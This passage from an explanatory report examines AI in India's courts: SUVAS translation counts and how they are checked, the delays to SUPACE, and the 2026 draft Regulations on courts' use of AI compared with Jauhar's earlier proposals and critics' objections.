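| 20 December 2024 | 36,324 | 42,765 | IANS |

The 36,000 figure is right for Hindi alone. The Hindi count reached it by August 2024 and then rose by only 53 in four and a half months, almost certainly because there was little left to translate. LegRAA's collection of "over 36,000" judgments is about the same size. For all languages together, 36,000 could have been correct only around the very end of 2023, and the ministry counted 16 languages that December, not 19. The white paper probably combined the Hindi total with a later list of languages.

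The totals are also easy to misread because they count translations, so a ruling available in Hindi and Punjabi counts twice. This is how the December 2024 figures can total 79,089, more than double the number of judgments on the portal in early 2023.

By 2025 the Court was translating into 18 languages, up from the original nine. The last detailed breakdown, from December 2023, showed very uneven coverage, with 3,574 translations in Punjabi and 1,172 in Tamil. Bengali had 39, though it was one of the original nine and has nearly 100 million speakers in India. Garo, Khasi and Konkani had one each.

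High Courts have since translated many of their own rulings. In early 2024 the ministry counted 4,983 translated High Court judgments nationwide. LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (10 October 2026) reported that the Allahabad court alone had put 100,000 online, free of charge, with AI assistance. The story's keywords include "SUVAS Cell".

### Checking the translations

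A committee headed by a Supreme Court judge, at first Justice Abhay S. Oka, oversees the translation work, and each High Court has a similar committee. Retired judges, lawyers and court translators check the translations line by line. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab cite a MediaNama report that checkers earned ₹100 a page.

The pace raises the question of how thoroughly the translations are checked. Between 5 August and 27 September 2024, the official count of translations into languages other than Hindi rose by 20,519, or about 390 a day. If a judgment averages 20 pages and a checker can get through 30 pages a day, that would take about 260 people working every day, weekends included. The High Courts may have had that many checkers between them, they may have uploaded a batch that had been checked earlier, or the counting method may have changed. The number of corrections checkers had to make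 would be a better measure of how well the software works than the number of translations put online.

No published test shows whether SUVAS ever reached the 90 per cent accuracy that the registry was aiming for in 2020. In his August 2025 answer, Meghwal listed translation accuracy among the challenges for AI in the courts. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab report that some people they consulted considered SUVAS less accurate than private vendors' tools. They give no figures and cite a single anonymous interview for the claim, so this is weak evidence.

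Article 348 of the Constitution requires Supreme Court proceedings to be in English, according to the ministry's 2024 answer on Hindi, so the English text of a judgment governs. A litigant who relied on a mistranslation would presumably lose to an opponent who relied on the English original. A High Court with permission to give judgments in Hindi or the state's official language must also issue an English translation under its own authority, so it would be vouching for any translation that software drafted.

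The official counts cover only judgments, not the police reports and trial records that delay appeals until someone translates them. They show that SUVAS has made the law much easier to read, especially in Hindi, but they don't show whether it has shortened any appeals.

### Why translation spread first

Translation is easier to check than research, because a bilingual reader can compare each sentence with the original but can't tell from a list of precedents which ones are missing. The courts have ended up roughly following the order the strategy paper recommended, starting with the less sensitive tool.

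Caution probably doesn't explain SUPACE's delay. The official explanation is a lack of processors, and the government went on to build LegRAA for the same purpose. The delay also didn't keep AI out of legal research, because judges could use products that the AI Committee had never examined while SUPACE was in testing. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found court staff already using free chatbots without approval, and describe a Bengaluru judge who in 2025 cited two non-existent Supreme Court judgments, possibly because of AI.

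## What rules did Jauhar ask for, and has the Court adopted them?

The Supreme Court launched SUVAS in 2019 and SUPACE in 2021 without publishing rules on how judges and staff should use them. DAKSH found that, as of May 2021, public information about the courts' AI came mainly from press releases and judges' assurances that software would not replace them. Five years later, the Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* reported that the Court had used SUPACE, translation software and automated transcripts without any overarching framework.

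### Jauhar's conditions in 2019

In the November 2019 Hindustan Times article, Jauhar asked for "concrete governance frameworks" and proposed four steps: gradual expansion, user feedback backed by impact studies, policy that changes with the evidence, and training. Jauhar wanted courts to base their experiments on research, not "experiential intuition".

The other steps depend heavily on the impact studies. If a court expands its use of the tools slowly but doesn't measure their effects, it learns only whether anyone complained. A useful study of SUVAS would compare how long criminal appeals waited for translated papers before and after the software was introduced, but no such study has surfaced.

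Jauhar warned about data because India had no data protection statute. The Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy in its *Puttaswamy* judgment, but that right doesn't determine how long a registry may keep a file or whether a software company may train a program on it. Those questions matter because court files hold medical records, witnesses' addresses and accounts of sexual offences.

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, which filled part of the gap. But the Act exempts courts from most of its duties when they process personal data for their judicial functions, so the courts still needed their own rules.

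### The 2021 roadmap

The strategy paper that Jauhar co-wrote is more specific about institutions. Its roadmap (pages 19–21), as the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy summarises it, begins with governance. The judiciary would adopt a charter to protect due process and constitutional rights, consult widely enough to win lawyers' confidence, promote research on governance and plan its training. It would then expand the AI Committee, publish open datasets and draw on private companies for new ideas. It would deploy AI in "generations", starting with administrative tools.

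The draft charter (pages 22–23) was a "conversation starter". Its principles are meant to improve the delivery of justice, secure individual rights and protect an "ecosystem" that can keep changing. Those aims are so broad that almost any court could endorse them. The roadmap is easier to test because readers can check whether a court published a dataset or enlarged a committee.

The call for open datasets is in tension with Jauhar's 2019 warning. The paper (page 5) treats open judicial data as a precondition for AI innovation. There is a good argument for this, since nobody else can build a rival tool or test the existing one for bias if only the Court and its supplier hold the data. But bulk data also makes it much easier to trace one person through thousands of cases. The two positions are compatible if courts remove identifying details and settle the rules before releasing any data, and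 the roadmap does put the charter first.

In 2019 Jauhar thought the possible gains in efficiency were too large to give up by banning AI until the rules were ready. By 2021 there was also a practical reason not to ban it, which Vidhi's summary mentions. The Court was already using these tools, so a ban would have meant withdrawing SUVAS. Starting with administration also lets courts make their less harmful mistakes first. A scheduling error may send a litigant on a wasted trip, and someone will probably notice it that day. An error in a bail tool could keep the accused in jail for months without anyone noticing.

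The lessons may not carry over, though. A court learns almost nothing about how one program ranks precedents from seeing another schedule hearings well. Experience of writing contracts, running trials and handling complaints does carry over. A staged plan also needs someone to decide when the first stage has succeeded, and Vidhi's summary mentions no test for that.

### Kerala's policy and the White Paper

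Kerala's High Court acted before the Supreme Court, issuing a policy in 2025 on AI tools for the district judiciary, the trial courts under its supervision. The Supreme Court's *White Paper on AI*, by Bhaskar and colleagues, cites the policy in support of two rules. Anyone who translates a legal text with AI should check the result or have a qualified translator check it, and courts may use AI under human supervision for routine tasks such as scheduling and standard notices. The paper says these tasks "support but do not influence" judges' decisions. This test is stricter than the usual promise that AI won't decide cases, and it is close to Jauhar's point that research can nudge a judge.

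The Kerala High Court has made the tool Adalat AI compulsory across the state for recording witnesses' statements, according to the Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026).

The Supreme Court's research centre published the white paper in November 2025. The paper recommends that courts set up AI ethics committees with at least one technical expert, build secure tools in-house and adopt a written policy with consequences for misuse. It also recommends that anyone who relies on AI-generated material name the tool and its version, that courts log each use and the human check on it, and that users not ask one generative tool to verify another's output.

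Another guideline bars using large language models in place of reliable legal research sources. This seems to conflict with the use of LegRAA, a generative research assistant that the same paper describes as already in use. Perhaps the guideline is aimed at public chatbots, since LegRAA draws on the Court's own judgments.

According to its introduction, the white paper makes recommendations on "curated datasets" and "phased implementation models", two themes of the 2021 roadmap, but its recommendations chapter covers neither. No court has to follow the white paper's advice in any case.

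### What the draft Regulations contain

On 3 June 2026 the AI Committee published its draft rules under the title *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*. The 57 regulations would be binding and would cover judicial and administrative work in every court in India, and in tribunals and in commissions that decide disputes.

Regulation 19 lists eleven kinds of permitted use, all of which need written approval and supervision by a nominated officer. SUVAS would fall under translation, for which a human must verify "accuracy and fidelity to the original". SUPACE would fall under the entry for legal research, precedent retrieval and document summarisation, which has no verification condition of its own. Regulation 8 requires "reasonable care" to verify any AI output, but the responsible officer may waive this by recording reasons.

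Regulation 8 has a second exception, which could matter more for SUPACE. Nobody has to verify each output of a tool used only for administrative functions once the AI Secretariat, a new supervisory office, has certified the tool as reliable. The draft defines an adjudicatory function as one that "directly involves the application of law to facts" to determine someone's rights, and an administrative function as any other. Finding precedents does not directly apply law to facts, so on a literal reading a research tool could count as administrative, and a judge could rely on its output without checking it. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since their examples of administrative work are clerical tasks such as issuing summonses. But the definition depends on the same distinction between research and decision that Jauhar doubted in 2023.

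Regulation 20 prohibits nine uses of AI. Courts may not use AI to score the risk that someone will reoffend or flee, or to predict how parties will behave, and they may not let it reach a judicial outcome on its own. The draft calls these prohibitions absolute, though several contain exceptions. For example, a court may train AI on personal data if the appropriate authority approves.

One of the nine would bar any "opaque, or unexplainable" system from work that may materially affect a person's rights. Under the draft, a system is explainable only if it can account for its reasoning and weightings in terms a non-specialist understands. A strict reading of that definition could exclude most tools built on large language models, possibly including LegRAA. But regulation 7 calls only for "heightened scrutiny" of opaque systems and restrictions on them in "high-risk applications". The final text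 will have to specify which rule prevails.

A permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court would set national standards, supported by five committees and a research centre. The Supreme Court and each High Court would have an AI Committee of at least three judges, with its own AI Secretariat. Before approving a tool, the authorities would need an assessment of its training data, its risks of bias and error, and how well it can explain its output. They could also order a time-limited trial with documented criteria, and no court could use the trial's output in a real decision. This would curb the open-ended free trials through which courts have acquired some of their AI.

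Suppliers would have to disclose technical documentation and submit to inspection. They could not retrain their models on court data without written consent, and the court would either own any tool built with its data or hold a permanent, free licence to it. The draft lets the Chief Justice set purchasing procedures, subject to procurement law and general requirements of transparency and competition.

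Courts would have to tell the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" in work that may affect their proceedings. This duty covers every permitted use, so litigants would learn what some of them have asked the Court about SUPACE through information requests. A party harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court concerned for a remedy.

The draft names neither SUPACE nor SUVAS. The AI Secretariat would have a year to review systems "already in use", which plainly include SUVAS. Shekhar and Shyam, in *Commitments Without Architecture*, assume that SUPACE would get the same review. But if SUPACE is still experimental when the rules take effect, it may not count as "in use". It would then need fresh approval and a full assessment first, which would be more demanding than the review.

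### The proposals compared with the draft

The table compares Jauhar's 2019 article and the 2021 strategy paper with the draft. "Adopted" means only that the draft contains the idea.

| Proposal | Made in | Draft Regulations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing charter | 2021 | Fourteen general principles | Adopted |
| Wide consultation | 2021 | Six weeks for public comment; lawyers but no litigants' representatives on the Apex Body | Partly adopted |
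| Larger AI Committee | 2021 | Apex Body, and a committee in every High Court | Adopted |
| Open datasets | 2021 | No provision | Absent |
| Administrative tools before decision tools | 2021 | Faster approval for some administrative tools, but no set order | Partly adopted |
| User feedback and impact studies | 2019, 2021 | Assessments, yearly audits and incident reports, but no regular channel for users' views on a tool | Partly adopted |
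| Rules that change with evidence | 2019 | Periodic review, at no fixed interval | Adopted |
| Training | 2019, 2021 | Regular training for judges, lawyers and staff | Adopted |
| Legal protection for data | 2019 | Limits on transferring data and training AI on it | Adopted |

The draft closely matches the strategy paper's proposals, but that doesn't show that the paper influenced it. The draft doesn't cite the paper, and no known document links the two. The drafters could have found most of these ideas elsewhere, such as in the UNESCO and foreign court guidance that the white paper surveys. The only proposal missing entirely is open datasets, which is also the most distinctive. The drafters may have left it out because the draft is meant to keep court data inside the courts.

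### Objections to the draft

Shekhar and Shyam complain that the draft never defines "high-risk", even though the label determines how much a supplier must explain. The closest it comes is a reference to applications that affect liberty or "any lawful right", which could describe nearly everything a court does. They propose three tiers, with scheduling at the bottom, legal research and translation in the middle, and anything that directly or indirectly affects bail, custody or sentencing at the top. These tiers would help with simple cases, but it's hard to classify a tool whose risk depends on the case. SUPACE would fall into both the middle and top tiers whenever a judge used it to research a bail application.

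The audit rule has drawn the most consistent criticism. Regulation 38 requires courts to conduct audits in-house and forbids sharing source code or datasets with outsiders for an off-site audit. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* argues for independent auditors bound by confidentiality, and so do Shekhar and Shyam. Shekhar and Shyam also claim that in-house auditors could not see inside the systems at all, or tell whether a translation tool's errors fall mainly on certain languages.

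That seems overstated. The draft gives the AI Secretariat a right to inspect suppliers' systems and data, and auditors can check whether a tool makes more errors in some languages than in others without seeing its source code, by testing the same number of documents in each language. A better objection is that the courts would be auditing tools they chose themselves. A court that has publicly announced a tool has little incentive to report that it fails in Bengali. The public also might not see the register that records audit results, because the draft makes its publication subject to confidentiality and security.

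The draft's special remedy for litigants is also narrow. It would not cover a mistranslated pleading, which can badly damage a case, because translation is a permitted use. Shekhar and Shyam would extend the remedy to harm from any AI system. The draft does preserve ordinary legal remedies and lets High Courts write procedures for AI grievances generally. But ordinary litigation is expensive, and a litigant who reads only one of the two languages may never discover a mistranslation.

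Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want Regulation 16 removed. It creates a presumption in favour of "responsible" AI adoption and requires written reasons for refusing or restricting a tool, which they argue reverses the proper burden of proof. They ask instead for a study of how courts already use AI, then pilots in a few courts and an independent assessment before any wider rollout. Their objection is a little weaker because courts need only seek out tools that "demonstrably" improve access to justice, reduce delay or increase efficiency. But the draft does not specify what would count as demonstrating this.

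Jauhar's published position falls between the two, since Jauhar also preferred adopting AI tools to avoiding them but wanted research to guide each step. A judge who must give written reasons for refusing a tool may find it easier to accept one on little evidence, which is roughly what Jauhar warned against.

Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R also fear that courts will depend on private, and perhaps foreign, companies for research and translation. They want public bodies such as the National Informatics Centre to build the tools instead. LegRAA shows that this is feasible, at least up to the pilot stage. The draft's contract terms would reduce the risk but not remove it, because a court that owns a tool may still need the supplier to keep it running.

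The Supreme Court Advocates on Record Association, a body of lawyers who practise before the Court, also urged caution in deploying AI, according to LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026).

### The case for the draft

If courts don't adopt these rules, they are likely to use AI without them. UNDP's *AI For Justice* (2026), the study by DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, found that courts often use AI experimentally or in "shadow" form. The public would learn more about SUPACE from even a flawed audit than it has since 2021.

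The ban on risk scores is also stronger than the rules in some other jurisdictions. The Supreme Court Observer notes that the EU's AI Act classifies many judicial uses as high-risk and regulates them, while the Indian draft prohibits scoring outright. Shekhar and Shyam, who are otherwise critical, count this among the draft's best provisions. They cite the case of Eric Loomis, whom an American court sentenced partly using a commercial risk score, without letting him examine how the program had produced it. The draft would prohibit Indian courts from using such a score.

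Suppliers often update commercial models, sometimes without notice, so a tool that passed its tests in January may behave differently by June. Unlike a single approval at launch, continuous monitoring and yearly audits are at least an attempt to deal with this.

### Still a draft

The Court first gave the public until 20 June 2026 to comment, then extended the deadline to 15 July (Supreme Court of India, *Extension of time for submission of views/comments*, 2026). On 24 November, Jagran still described the rules as a draft and SUPACE as experimental. No notification bringing the Regulations into force by early December has been found.

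Even a final text would take effect at different times in different courts. The Chief Justice of India would set the date for the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court would set it for that court and the courts below it. Each could choose different dates for different provisions. Litigants in one state might therefore have a right to know about AI use years before litigants in another.

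No comment by Jauhar on the draft has been found. Two current Vidhi researchers wrote *Inside SC's proposed regulations for AI use in courts* (2026), an opinion piece in The Indian Express.

Judges have continued to argue about where AI belongs in the courts. On 28 November the former chief justice D.Y. Chandrachud endorsed using it for transcription, translation and listing, tasks similar to those in the first stage of the 2021 roadmap. *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The best use of AI in a court is the boring one." *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts* (Roy, 2026) reports that Bagchi had proposed round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent a week earlier. He also wanted AI to take over procedural directions and requests for early hearings. Under the current draft, a human judge would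 still have to decide each divorce.
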